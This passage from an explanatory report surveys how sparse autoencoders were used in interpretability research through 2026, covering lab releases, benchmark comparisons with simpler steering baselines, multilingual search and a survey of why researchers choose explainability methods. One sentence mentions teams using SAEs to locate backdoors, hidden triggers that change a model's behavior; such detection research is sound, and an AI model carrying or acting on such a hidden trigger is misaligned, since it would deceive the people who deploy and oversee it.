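A release from a prominent laboratory can also create demand. Google DeepMind said that ARENA, a training program for people entering AI safety, would update its course material to use the new suite. ARENA's students would then learn interpretability with ready-made SAEs, and some would probably use them in their first projects.

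### Where researchers used SAEs in 2026

SAE research continued in universities and spread to new kinds of model. In the collection by Lamsiyah and colleagues, one study from 2025 and eleven from 2026 focused mainly on speech and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Other teams used SAEs to locate backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behavior) and to detect answers that a document does not support.

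SAEs have a practical use in multilingual search. LangSAE removes information about language from the vectors that a search engine uses to compare texts, so that a question in one language can match a document in another. Removing a known concept in this way is an exception to the rule that SAEs are useful only for discovery.

The clearest evidence of adoption by companies is continued development, such as the 2026 releases from Alibaba and Anthropic. Researchers have also published SAE work in the industry tracks of language-processing conferences, including a 2025 paper on measuring how similar companies are. These papers show commercial interest, but neither they nor the releases show how many products depend on SAEs.

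The study of medical triage advice is one example from another science. In September 2026, Zhong, Keith and Field explored whether SAEs could help researchers account for other influences when estimating causal effects from text. These studies show that SAEs have spread beyond people who study language models for their own sake, but they are too few to show how common SAEs are in these fields.

SAELens downloads rose up to May 2026. The rise is hard to interpret, but it gives no sign that people stopped using the software after the March post.

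### Suitable tasks or convenient tools

Researchers may have kept using SAEs because they had learned which tasks SAEs suit. If so, work on discovery should have grown relative to work on detecting and controlling known concepts. The survey's categories don't match this distinction exactly, but they show little sign of such a shift. Safety and alignment, where researchers often want to control a known behavior, accounted for 11 percent of the studies in 2024 and 2025 and 14 percent in 2026. Text analysis, a natural place for discovery, fell from five studies to two. Work on some of the 2026 papers began before the June 2025 argument for discovery, so a shift could still come.

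Researchers also continued to test SAEs on tasks where simpler methods had an advantage. In CLaS-Bench, a 2026 benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, steering with a difference of average activations scored 84.5, while the same approach applied to SAE latents scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap. But the benchmark included the simple baseline that critics had wanted, which is a good sign.

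Alternatively, free tools may keep a method in use whatever its merits. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners why they had chosen a particular explainability method, and let them give several reasons. Eighteen mentioned ease of use or good documentation, 16 popularity, and only 10 rigorous research support. Eight had either not checked whether their explanations matched the model's behavior or had assumed that they did.

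The survey is small, and its most common answer has a margin of error of about 17 points. Most respondents had used feature attribution, an older family of methods that estimates how much each part of an input affects the output. The results support the idea that convenience matters in explainability generally, but they don't show why people chose SAEs.

Free downloads can't fully explain why researchers still use SAEs. The large suites cover language models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen, but not speech recognizers or the model behind LangSAE's search vectors. Researchers who study those usually have to train their own SAEs, so they must expect some benefit beyond easy availability. But they can use free training software, and small models keep the cost down, so this is weaker evidence than if every project cost thousands of dollars.

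Availability probably has more influence on which language models researchers study, as the continued use of Gemma 2 suggests. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with a well-tuned linear probe for a known target and using an SAE when the same set of latents can help with many questions. Researchers could count recent papers to see whether people who download SAEs follow this advice as often as people who train their own. If people who download SAEs used them for known targets much more often, and skipped the probe, convenience would better explain their choice.
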